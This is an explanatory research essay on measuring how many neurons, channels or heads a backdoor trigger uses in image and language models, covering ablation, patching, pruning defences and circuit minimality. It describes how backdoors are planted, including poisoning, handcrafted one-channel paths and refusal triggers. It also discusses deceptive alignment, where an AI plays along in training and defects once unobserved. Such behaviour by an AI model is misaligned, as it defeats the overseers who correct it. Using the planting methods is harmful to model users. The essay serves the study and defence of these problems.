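# How much of a trained network a backdoor trigger occupies: measuring the minimal circuit

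## Backdoors, triggers and the question of how much of a network they use

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network works normally, so a user who tests it on ordinary data sees nothing wrong. Security researchers worry about backdoors because companies download networks or pay others to train them, and often cannot check what went into the training. Many of these researchers also call backdoors "trojans". *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, defines a trojan as a backdoor that makes a network behave in a specific way on a specific trigger.

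Some part of a backdoored network has to recognise the trigger and change the output. Researchers have measured the size of that part by counting neurons, attention heads or individual weights. Interpreting those counts requires knowing what these units are and what it means to switch one off.

### The parts of a network

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. A common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Training makes many small adjustments to the weights and constants (the network's parameters), each of which slightly reduces the network's error on example data.

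Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, an early paper on removing backdoors, call a neuron active if its output is above zero and dormant if its output is zero. Their method uses averages over many inputs, though, so in practice a dormant neuron is one with little or no activation on clean inputs (those without the trigger).

Networks for images mostly use convolutional layers. A filter is a small block of weights that slides across the image, or across the previous layer's output, and computes the same weighted sum at every location. The resulting map of activations, one for each location, is called a channel. Liu and colleagues use the word "neuron" loosely, so when they write about pruning a neuron in a convolutional layer, they mean deleting a whole channel.

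Language models use a different layout, the transformer. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer adds to this stream, and nothing else connects one layer to the next, so a signal from an early layer has to travel through the stream to reach the output.

Each transformer layer adds to the stream through its attention heads and its MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions by computing a weight for each earlier position and adding a weighted mixture of what is stored there. The MLP is a small network of ordinary neurons that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position, the only one with access to the whole text, into a score for every possible next token. A trigger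 further back must therefore affect the final position before it can change the next word.

Any of these parts can be the unit of measurement. A single attention head contains many weights, so counts of heads and weights are on quite different scales.

### A pair of sunglasses and a phrase

Liu and colleagues reproduced a face-recognition backdoor, first devised by Chen and colleagues, using photographs of 1,283 people. They picked 180 of these people at random, pasted the same pair of sunglasses onto their faces and changed the label on those pictures to the name of one target person. Then they trained the network on the altered collection. The network recognises people normally unless they are wearing those glasses, in which case it names the target. In the paper's illustration, it identifies Mark Wahlberg in the glasses as A.J. Cook. The glasses are the trigger, and the wrong name is the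 payload, the general term for what a network does when the trigger is present.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means changing training examples so that ordinary training produces the backdoor. An attacker with access to the finished network can instead edit its weights directly. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks on language models, includes both methods.

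One of the payloads in that benchmark is refusal. Li and colleagues took harmless instructions from a public dataset, added a phrase such as "Current year: 2024" or "Discussing OpenAI" at the start, and replaced the proper answer with an apology and a refusal. They fine-tuned existing chat models on a mixture of these examples and unmodified ones. The training objective is a weighted sum of two errors, one for clean prompts with normal answers and one for triggered prompts with the attacker's answers. The simplest way to reduce both errors is to answer when the phrase is absent and refuse when it is present.

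Reese and colleagues describe image triggers that work only on one class of object, in one part of the picture or in one colour. To make a trigger depend on the class, the programme's engineers also put the same patch on objects of other classes and kept the correct labels, so that the patch alone no longer predicted a wrong answer. A network trained this way has to detect the combination of patch and class. Payloads vary as much. Some of the programme's language models answered the user's question properly and then added an advertisement for a fictional product, which they had often written themselves. There is no reason to expect all these backdoors to use the same amount of the network.

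Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, which an attacker needs to keep high or the user will reject the network. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. The definition of a successful attack varies between studies. For the sunglasses trigger, Liu and colleagues counted the triggered test images that the network assigned to the target person. For a traffic-sign backdoor where any wrong answer would do, they used a formula based on how far accuracy falls when the trigger is present.

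The definition of attack success rate (ASR) matters more with language. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), a study of small models that learn from another model's outputs, compared searching for the exact refusal sentence with using a second language model as a judge. The search missed refusals worded differently. Some models said they didn't understand the question, others said they were unable to answer, and a few gave the trigger word as the reason they could not reply. If a researcher removes some units from such a model and it stops producing the exact sentence but still declines in other words, the reported ASR will fall even though the backdoor is still there.

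The attack success rate (ASR) should also be compared with a baseline, because a sentiment classifier with two labels gives the attacker's label to many clean sentences, often correctly. Li and colleagues therefore report the rate both with and without the trigger.

### Switching units off and copying them across

Pruning means permanently deleting units from a network. Engineers first used it to make networks run with less computation, since many units contribute little. Ablation is an experiment in which the researcher switches a unit off, runs the network and looks at what has changed. Switching a unit off can mean setting its output to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to the value it had on some other input. These options can give different results, partly because the rest of the network may never receive a zero from that unit in normal use.

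A researcher can rank units by ablating them one at a time. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes scoring attention heads this way, by averaging the effect that ablating a head has on the backdoor's target output.

Activation patching works in the opposite direction. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, used it on a model that switches from English to French after three particular Latin words. The method takes three runs:

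1. The researcher runs the model on a text with the trigger and stores the activation of every unit of interest.
2. The researcher runs it again with the trigger's tokens replaced by noise, so that the output goes back to English.
3. The researcher repeats the noisy run but, at one unit, puts in the activation stored from the triggered run.

If French becomes likelier in the last run, that unit carries some of the trigger's effect, and the size of the shift measures how much. (Kulumba and colleagues call the triggered run the "clean" one, following the custom in this kind of work. Elsewhere in the backdoor literature "clean" means the reverse.)

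Patching tests whether a unit can restore the payload, and ablation tests whether the payload depends on it. A unit may score high on one test and low on the other. If two heads perform the same function, for instance, ablating either one alone may change almost nothing, although patching either one restores part of the effect.

A circuit is the set of units that together produce a behaviour, along with the connections between them. If the network is drawn as a graph, with units as points and the flow of numbers as lines, a circuit is a subgraph. Kulumba and colleagues define it as a minimal subgraph, but "minimal" could mean either the fewest units whose removal stops the payload or the fewest that can produce it on their own, and these may not be the same units.

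### Why anyone wants to know the size

The size of a backdoor matters partly because a defender would like to remove it and leave the rest of the network intact, which is easier if the backdoor is small and separate.

The other part comes from an argument about what training tends to produce. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the idea of deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues its training objective only as a means to some other end. Such a system would behave well for as long as that served its purpose, and could behave differently once it found signs that training was over. From the outside, the network appears to have one objective in ordinary conditions and another under a special condition, so it needs a switch between the two, which a network with a single objective does not need.

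Whether training would favour or avoid such a network depends in part on how much of the network's capacity the extra machinery uses. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses this argument in detail, and one of its measures is "parameter simplicity", roughly the number of parameters a network uses to encode a given procedure. Parameters that one task does not need are free for others, so a network that uses fewer parameters per task should perform better, and training selects for performance. Training may also favour simple solutions for their own sake. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes simplicity bias as a tendency of learning algorithms to find solutions that encode simple functions, and relates it to description length, the number of bits needed to specify something in a fixed code.

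Simplicity can be used to argue for or against training producing a schemer, a system that plays along during training to serve a goal its designers did not intend. Many different goals would give a system a reason to play along, so training could settle on a very simple one, whereas the intended goal may be complicated. Evan Hubinger has made an argument of this form, in which the networks being compared share a world model and planning procedure and differ only in their goals. Carlsmith doubts that the rest would be the same. A schemer also has to reason about why reward is useful to it and when to defect, and this reasoning might take extra parameters.

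That objection is much weaker, at least for the switching itself, if a network can change from one behaviour to another using a tiny fraction of its units. If the change takes up a good share of the network, any pressure in training to use fewer parameters works against it. Carlsmith leans towards the view that such differences in parameter use are too small to matter next to other considerations, though he thinks they could matter more early in training, when fewer parameters are doing useful work. He also gives more weight to the time a schemer spends on extra reasoning, which a count of units does not measure, than to any parameters it saves by having a simpler goal.

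The trigger of a backdoored network is known, so a researcher can run the same photograph with and without the trigger glasses and attribute any difference inside the network to them. Nobody can measure the switch in a hypothetical deceptive network, because nobody knows what condition would set it off. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) formalizes a backdoor as a pair of functions, an original *f* and a backdoored *f*\*, that differ on at most a small fraction ε of ordinary inputs but do differ on the trigger *x*\*. Researchers measuring real networks are trying to find what in the parameters accounts for that difference.

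### What a planted trigger leaves out

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's companion piece to that paper, contains the case for using backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment and much of the case against. The well-behaved network corresponds to the original function, the deceptive network to the backdoored function, and the clue that training is over to the trigger. But an adversary inserts a backdoor, whereas deceptive alignment arises from ordinary training, and its trigger depends on the system's own reasoning about its situation.

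ARC found that the difference undermines one of its own results. In the formal game of Christiano and colleagues, the trigger is chosen at random after the original function is fixed. A defender can therefore train several fresh copies on samples of the network's behaviour and take a vote of their outputs, because the samples will probably miss the trigger. This doesn't protect against a condition that the system works out for itself, and the fresh copies might well develop the same problem.

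The difference also matters for size, though it is hard to say in which direction. A pair of glasses or a fixed phrase always looks much the same, so a few units might be enough to match it. A condition such as "nobody is checking this" has no fixed appearance, and recognising it could take far more machinery. It could also take hardly any, if the network already represents that condition for other purposes and the switch only has to connect to it. The size of the payload is uncertain too. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that refusal backdoors are harder to suppress than others, probably because they reuse the model's machinery for refusing harmful requests. A second objective might also reuse existing machinery, or it might need much more of its own than a fixed label or a stock apology does.

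Some trigger conditions arise without anyone planting them. Reese and colleagues use the term "natural trojans" for shortcuts that a network picks up from its data, such as a link between cows and grassy backgrounds, and that an attacker could exploit like a planted trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case that worries people. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. The models gave acceptable answers to general questions, but when the same questions mentioned fishing or the sea, some answers became harmful in ways unrelated to cooking. The researchers had linked the poison to fish on purpose and wrote the fishing and sea questions to test that cue, but they never trained the models on bad answers to such questions. They trained the models through OpenAI's interface and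 measured what the models wrote, so how much of each network the trigger uses is unknown.

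## Deciding what to count: three sizes of the same circuit

A "minimal" circuit can mean the fewest units whose removal disables the trigger, or the fewest that work alone. A third size is the fewest units anyone has used to build such a trigger directly. The three numbers can differ a good deal.

Here *f* is the backdoored network. Each definition needs a tolerance α for the attack success rate (ASR) and a tolerance δ for clean behaviour, because real ablations nearly always disturb something besides their target.

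- *Removal set*: a set of units such that, when the researcher ablates them, the ASR is at most α and clean accuracy is at most δ below that of *f*.
- *Sufficient set*: a set of units such that, when the researcher ablates every other unit, the ASR is at most α below that of *f* and the payload appears on at most a share δ of clean inputs.
- *Smallest built circuit*: the smallest number of units whose weights someone has set directly to obtain a network with an ASR of at least 1 − α and clean accuracy at most δ below that of the network they started from.

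A sufficient set needs a different clean condition because a network with nearly everything switched off can't do its ordinary work, so its clean accuracy means little. But without any clean condition, a single unit that always pushes the output towards the attacker's label would qualify, even though it doesn't respond to the trigger.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study the first two kinds of set for network behaviour in general, calling them "circuit ablation" and "sufficient circuit". Their ablation problem doesn't require the network to keep its clean behaviour. A defender needs that requirement, because ablating the whole network would remove any backdoor.

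### Three networks that compute the same function

Suppose the input has two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each either 0 or 1, and the trigger is *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1. A hidden neuron computes ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The network takes a weighted sum of the outputs of all such neurons, and the payload appears when the sum exceeds 5.

| Network | Neurons | Output weight of each | Smallest removal set | Smallest sufficient set |
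|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 1 | 7 | 6 |

In B, either neuron alone contributes 6, which is enough for the payload, so a defender has to switch off both. In C, any six of the twelve neurons also contribute 6, so the payload still works after six are switched off. Switching off a seventh lowers the total to 5, which is too little.

In all three networks the total is 12 on the trigger and 0 on every other input, so no test of inputs and outputs could tell them apart. The smallest built circuit for this function is A, which has one neuron. The counts in the table therefore describe how each network implements the function, rather than the function itself. If someone reports that a backdoor occupies seven neurons, that count applies to one network, and another network could implement the same backdoor with one neuron.

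Ablating one neuron at a time in B and C would make every neuron look irrelevant, as it would with two attention heads that do the same job.

Both set sizes also depend on the threshold, which in a real network corresponds roughly to the ordinary answer's lead that the trigger must overcome. If the threshold in C were 11.5, the payload would need all twelve neurons, so the smallest sufficient set would have twelve neurons. The smallest removal set would have only one, because a defender could stop the payload by removing any of them. A mechanism can therefore have a small removal set even if it uses many units, when all of them have to work.

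If the researcher uses the same ablation and cut-off for both kinds of set, and ignores clean behaviour, a removal set is any set of units whose removal leaves an insufficient set. If adding units to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, a removal set must therefore contain at least one unit from every sufficient set. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove a duality between circuits and small "blocking" subgraphs, and use it to find circuits with stronger guarantees of smallness.

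All these counts assume that ablating a neuron means setting its output to zero. If the researcher instead replaces the output with its average over a set of inputs, half of which contain the trigger, every ablated neuron stays at 0.5. In A, the total becomes 6 on every input, so the payload is always on. In B and C, the total on triggered inputs never falls below 6, however many neurons the researcher ablates. None of the three networks therefore has a removal set under this ablation. The average over clean inputs alone is zero, so using it gives the same counts as in the table.

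Different ablations can also give different results in real models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, ten questions about capital cities with two options each, and selected 12 neurons that had a large effect when zeroed. Zeroing all 12 cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions also made almost no difference. Their activations hardly vary between questions, so zeroing them removes a constant that the rest of the model relies on. A neuron like that could be included in a removal set found by zeroing even if its output is the same with and without the trigger. Replacing its output with the value from a clean input would reveal the error.

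### How few units a built trigger needs

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, built AND, OR and NOT gates from one neuron each. The hidden neuron in network A is such an AND gate. Any rule about yes-or-no features can be built from these three operations, so if a network already computes the features a trigger depends on, combining them into a condition takes about one neuron per operation.

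Hong and colleagues' backdoors in image classifiers were larger. They used 3–10% of the neurons in each fully connected layer, where every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, and typically one to three filters in the first convolutional layer. Across four datasets and four network designs, the ASR was at least 96%, and clean accuracy fell by about 3% or less. A patch of pixels is harder to separate from ordinary image content than two binary inputs are from each other. Hong and colleagues also wanted backdoors that would survive removal attempts, and did not try to minimize the count.

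Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) built a much narrower backdoor in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, and found that a path one channel wide is often enough in a modern image network. In VGG-16, a standard image classifier, such a path gave an ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.02%. The usual version of VGG-16 has 4,224 channels across 13 convolutional layers, so one channel per layer is about 0.3% of the total. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and many more classes, they achieved an ASR above 99% in a VGG network and lost less than 1% of clean accuracy.

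These results prove that an ordinary image network can hold a working trigger in a very small part of itself. The number is an upper bound on how many units are necessary, so later constructions can only lower it. It doesn't measure how many units training would use if nothing restricted it, and training could well produce network C even though A exists. Both teams worked with visual patterns, and I would not expect the figures to apply to a trigger that depends on the meaning of a text.

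### Minimal sets and minimum sets

A set is minimal if removing any unit makes it fail its test. It is a minimum set if no smaller set passes. Suppose a fourth network, D, has the same kind of hidden neuron and output weights of 6, 2, 2 and 2. The total is again 12, so D computes the same function as A, B and C. The neuron with weight 6 is sufficient alone. The three neurons with weight 2 are sufficient together, since their weights also total 6, and dropping any one of them stops the payload. Both sets are minimal, but only the single neuron is a minimum set. A researcher who reports the other three has correctly identified a minimal circuit, but one three times as large as necessary.

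A common search procedure can return either set. It starts with the whole network, tests each unit in turn, and drops any whose absence makes no difference. If it tests the heavy neuron in D first, it drops that neuron, because the light ones still add up to 6, and then it can't drop anything else. If it tests a light neuron first, it is left with the heavy one.

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a toy circuit of six units. The circuit outputs the exclusive-or (XOR) of all six units, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Unit 1 outputs *x*₂, units 2 and 3 both output *x*₁, units 4 and 5 both output *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, and unit 6 always outputs 0. The duplicates cancel, so the circuit outputs *x*₂.

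| Grade | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one unit is indispensable to the set | Units 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Dropping any single unit breaks the set | Units 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Dropping any group of units breaks the set | Units 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller set works | Unit 1 |

A search that drops one unit at a time keeps units 1, 2 and 3 in the reported circuit, even though units 2 and 3 cancel each other and could be dropped together. This can happen when some units push towards the payload and others push against it, because dropping only one of a cancelling pair leaves the other unopposed. It can't happen in networks A to D, where every neuron pushes towards the payload.

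Stronger guarantees take more tests. For a network of *n* units, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal set in about log *n* tests. One pass through all the units takes *n* tests and still guarantees only a quasi-minimal set. Repeating the pass until it removes nothing gives a locally minimal set, but can take on the order of *n*² tests. For a million units, the three methods take roughly 20 tests, a million tests, and up to about a trillion tests, respectively.

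### Why a reported size is usually an upper bound

No efficient procedure is likely to find the minimum in every network. Adolfi and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether at most *u* neurons of a multilayer perceptron can, on their own, reproduce the network's output on a single input. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists think that none exists. Deciding whether ablating at most *u* neurons can change the output is also NP-complete. Finding a backdoor's smallest removal set is no easier in general, because this ablation problem is the special case with one triggered input and no limit on damage to the network's behavior on clean inputs.

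Finding the smallest sufficient set generally remains intractable even when the network is shallow. Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within some fixed number of neurons of the minimum. Counting the sufficient sets is also intractable, so a researcher who has found one can't readily learn how many others exist. If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs instead of a known list, the problem is in an even harder complexity class.

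These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have some regularity that makes the search easier, but Adolfi and colleagues say the experimental evidence so far is against this. They show that an efficient algorithm can find a quasi-minimal sufficient set, meaning a sufficient set that fails if one known unit is removed but may contain many superfluous units. They think this is why procedures that drop one component at a time often give interesting results that aren't minimal. If a paper reports a sufficient set of 40 neurons from such a search, the smallest sufficient set has at most 40 neurons and may have fewer.

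Researchers can test every subset of neurons once they have narrowed the candidates to a handful. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, thirty have about a billion, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons for each of a series of two-step questions in three small language models. The work followed a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from a larger model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from Scar to Simba, the intermediate step in the riddle. Yavuz wanted to know how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary.

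Yavuz patched in the activations that the 12 neurons had on a question about the first step alone. This shifted the model's preference to the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did. The smallest subset that could cause the shift had between one and eight neurons. For the *Lion King* question, it had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

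In 17 of those 28 cases, Yavuz also found two subsets that were each enough and had no neuron in common. Such pairs appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had a weak preference for its original answer and in 4 of the 13 where the preference was strong, though Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the results. Network C follows the same pattern. At a threshold of 5, its neurons can be split into two sufficient groups of six, but at a threshold of 6, a sufficient group needs seven neurons, so any two must overlap. Yavuz studied ordinary questions and tested only subsets of 12 neurons selected in advance, so how often backdoors have such alternatives is an open question.

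Network C has 924 sufficient sets of six neurons, all equally good, so two teams could correctly report sets with little or no overlap for the same backdoor. Earlier work that Yavuz cites found the same problem in tiny networks, where researchers could list every candidate circuit and saw that several reproduced the same behaviour.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives. Such a test is fairly easy with a backdoor, because one can run the same search on a copy of the network that never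 had the backdoor.

### Whether to count neurons

The choice of unit can change the circuit's mechanism as well as its size. Each neuron in network C has two input weights, a constant of −1 and an output weight, so a sufficient set of six neurons contains 24 parameters. If the researcher can switch off parameters separately, nine are enough. Without its constant, a neuron outputs 2 on the trigger and 1 when only one feature is present. Three such neurons total 6 on the trigger and at most 3 otherwise, so they pass both tests. Switching off the constants has therefore created a mechanism that the original network never used. The same can happen when an algorithm learns a mask over the weights.

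Counting whole neurons raises a different problem, because one neuron may do several jobs. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The best-known example, a neuron in an image network, responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting concepts share them. Sharing causes interference when two concepts occur together, so it does the least harm when the concepts are rare, as a trigger normally is in clean data.

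If superposition is common, a trigger could occupy a small part of each of a hundred neurons that also have other functions. Its sufficient set would be large, and ablating those neurons would damage clean behaviour. Many researchers therefore count learned features instead. They train a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to express the network's activations as combinations of features from a long list, with only a few active at once. A trigger might then be a single feature, but the count would also depend on the second model.

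The case for returning to neurons has become much stronger in the past few months. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He also thinks that researchers, himself included, misread the classic evidence for superposition. His figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by his colleagues Tigges, Kowal et al. (2026), accepts that some neurons really are polysemantic.

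*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) reaches a similar view by examining both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs suggest two unrelated jobs, but it adds the same thing to the output in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

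Many neurons can share the same function, even when each one's function is clear. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. This resembles network C, where every neuron is easy to understand and the smallest removal set contains seven of them. But neuron circuits needn't be enormous. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and that about a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement.

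Whatever the unit, the share of a network being counted can fall while the number of units rises. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of one model, and its prediction error rose by 2.9%. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) held the rise in error at 2.9% across 23 open models and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A backdoor with the same number of neurons in both models would take up a share 36 times smaller in the larger one, so a comparison across model sizes needs both the share and the count.

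Apart from superposition, backdoors may share neurons with the model's ordinary computation simply because fine-tuning reuses functions that the neurons already had. Shone and Dunlap reached that conclusion about fine-tuning in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) by comparing fine-tuned models, some of them backdoored, with their original versions neuron by neuron. If a trigger works through neurons that the model needs for clean text, the size of its smallest removal set depends heavily on δ, and with δ close to zero there may be no removal set.

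## Pruning neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs

If a trigger shares its neurons with ordinary computation, a defender can't delete it without damaging that computation. The earliest evidence suggested that the two use separate neurons. In 2017 researchers found neurons that were inactive on ordinary images and active when the trigger was present. A year later, two of them helped build a defence that lets a defender delete such neurons without knowing the trigger. The defence also produces a percentage that is easy to mistake for the size of the backdoor.

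### Neurons that respond only to the trigger

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) poisoned the training data of two image networks. The smaller one classified handwritten digits and had 16 filters in its first convolutional layer. Its trigger was a bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner of the image. In one version of the attack, the trigger made the network output the next digit up. When the researchers plotted the first-layer filters of networks trained this way, some filters appeared to detect only the trigger.

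The larger network found and classified US traffic signs. Its trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Gu and colleagues saw no dedicated filters in its first layer. They suggested that the network builds its detector over several layers, starting from edges and patches of colour, because signs and the stickers on them appear in photographs at many sizes and angles. In the last convolutional layer, they found three groups of neurons that were active when the sticker was present and inactive otherwise. The other neurons in that layer responded the same way with and without the sticker. They plotted the average activations but did not report how many neurons were in the three groups.

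A neuron can respond to a trigger without helping to produce the payload. A second experiment, in which Gu and colleagues adapted the network to Swedish signs, provides some evidence that these neurons did help. They retrained the fully connected layers from scratch on clean images and left the convolutional layers as they were, so the same neurons still fired on the sticker. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of signs with the sticker.

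The researchers then returned to the original network, multiplied the input weights of the three groups by a constant, and adapted it again. Accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the sticker and 68.3% on clean ones with a factor of 20, and to 30.8% and 59.4% with a factor of 100. The larger fall on signs with the sticker would be expected if the neurons carry the trigger's effect. But clean accuracy would hardly have changed if the amplified neurons had been completely inactive on clean images, so "active only with the trigger" was an approximation even in the original case.

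### Pruning from the quietest neuron up

Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in the sunglasses network and in a network that recognises spoken digits. They reasoned that a network must have spare capacity if it can learn a backdoor and keep its accuracy, and that the dormant neurons are where the spare capacity is. Their pruning defence has three steps:

1. Run the network on clean validation data and record the average activation of each neuron.
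2. Delete the neuron with the lowest average and measure clean accuracy again.
3. Keep deleting the quietest remaining neuron until clean accuracy has dropped by more than 4%.

None of these steps uses the trigger. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, where a "neuron" is a whole channel. Later layers represent features more sparsely, so deleting a channel there changes the network's behavior more.

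Pruning had roughly three phases. At first nothing changed, because the least active neurons were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs. Then pruning reached neurons that only the trigger activates, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell while clean accuracy stayed high. Finally, pruning reached neurons needed to classify clean inputs, clean accuracy fell too, and the defence stopped.

In all three networks, the attack success rate (ASR) dropped sharply once the researchers had pruned between 68% and 82% of the layer, while clean accuracy was still close to its original level. A defender can't measure the ASR without the trigger, so the only option is to keep pruning until clean accuracy suffers. By then, the ASR had fallen from 99% to 0% for the sunglasses, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

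Some of the remaining 35% ASR on traffic signs may have nothing to do with the backdoor. This ASR counts any wrong answer as a success and is calculated as 1 minus the ratio of triggered accuracy to clean accuracy. A sticker can make a sign harder to recognise even for a network without a backdoor. In earlier experiments by Gu and colleagues, such a network scored 90.0% on clean signs and 82.0% on signs with the yellow square, which gives an ASR of about 9% by this formula.

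### Why 68% to 82% is not the size of the backdoor

The last convolutional layer of the speech network has 256 channels, so 68% to 82% of it is 174 to 210 channels. The channels deleted by the time the ASR collapses form a removal set, but the smallest removal set can be far smaller. Most of the deleted channels contributed to neither behaviour and were deleted first only because they were the least active on clean inputs.

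Suppose a layer has 100 channels, of which 60 are silent on all inputs, 8 respond only to the trigger and 32 respond to clean inputs. If the 8 trigger channels have slightly higher average activations on clean inputs than the 60 silent ones, the procedure prunes them later.

| Channels pruned | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 99% |
| 60 | 98% | 99% |
| 64 | 98% | 55% |
| 68 | 98% | 2% |
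| 75 | 93% | 2% |

The ASR collapses at 68% pruning, yet the trigger occupies only eight channels. A better estimate of the trigger's size is the number of channels pruned in the second phase, between the last point where the ASR is intact (60) and the point where it has collapsed (68).

This estimate can still be too high. The ranking can't separate channels that are inactive on all inputs from those that are inactive only on clean inputs, since both may have an average clean activation of exactly zero. If the eight trigger channels were scattered at random among the first 68, pruning would on average remove the first at about the eighth deletion and the last at about the 61st. The ASR could then decline over more than fifty deletions, most of which would remove channels irrelevant to the trigger.

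Redundancy causes the opposite error. In network C from the previous section, pruning the neurons one by one would have no effect until the seventh deletion, which would stop the payload. The pruning curve would drop at a single deletion, even though the smallest removal set contains seven neurons. A sharp drop therefore does not prove that the backdoor is small.

A researcher who knows the trigger can do better by recording average activations on triggered inputs as well. Channels that are quiet on both kinds of input can stay in the network. The researcher then prunes only the channels that are quiet on clean inputs and active on triggered ones. If the ASR collapses, these channels are a removal set on their own, and restoring them one at a time shows which deletions were unnecessary. If it doesn't collapse, the backdoor also works through neurons that clean inputs activate. (Other pruning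 scores measure a neuron's sensitivity to the trigger instead of its silence.)

Even an exact count of the backdoor's units in the last convolutional layer would leave out those in other layers. Gu and colleagues' digit network had trigger filters in its first layer, while the detector in their traffic-sign network seems to have formed gradually across layers. The fully connected layers also have to turn the detector's output into a wrong answer. Deleting a few channels late in the network can disable the backdoor without showing how many units it contains.

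### Clean and triggered behaviour in the same neurons

In these early experiments, triggers often activate neurons that are dormant on clean inputs, but a backdoor can work without such neurons. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls training can make clean and triggered inputs activate the same small group of neurons. In the last convolutional layer, this group was about 3% of the neurons in the traffic-sign network and 15% in the speech network. The rest of the layer was dormant on both kinds of input.

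In a layer with 256 channels, 3% is about eight. Those eight channels carried both ordinary sign classification and the backdoor, so the backdoor needed at most eight in that layer. The pruning threshold for the ordinary backdoors would give an estimate of around two hundred. The two figures come from differently trained networks, and the smaller one is evidence of how few channels can be enough, not of how many a backdoor uses after ordinary training.

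Pruning inactive neurons did little against the backdoors that shared neurons with clean inputs. In the face network, clean accuracy fell below 23% before the attack success rate (ASR) dropped. In the speech network, lowering the ASR to 13% reduced clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary backdoor. In the traffic-sign network, the ASR stayed high while clean accuracy fell.

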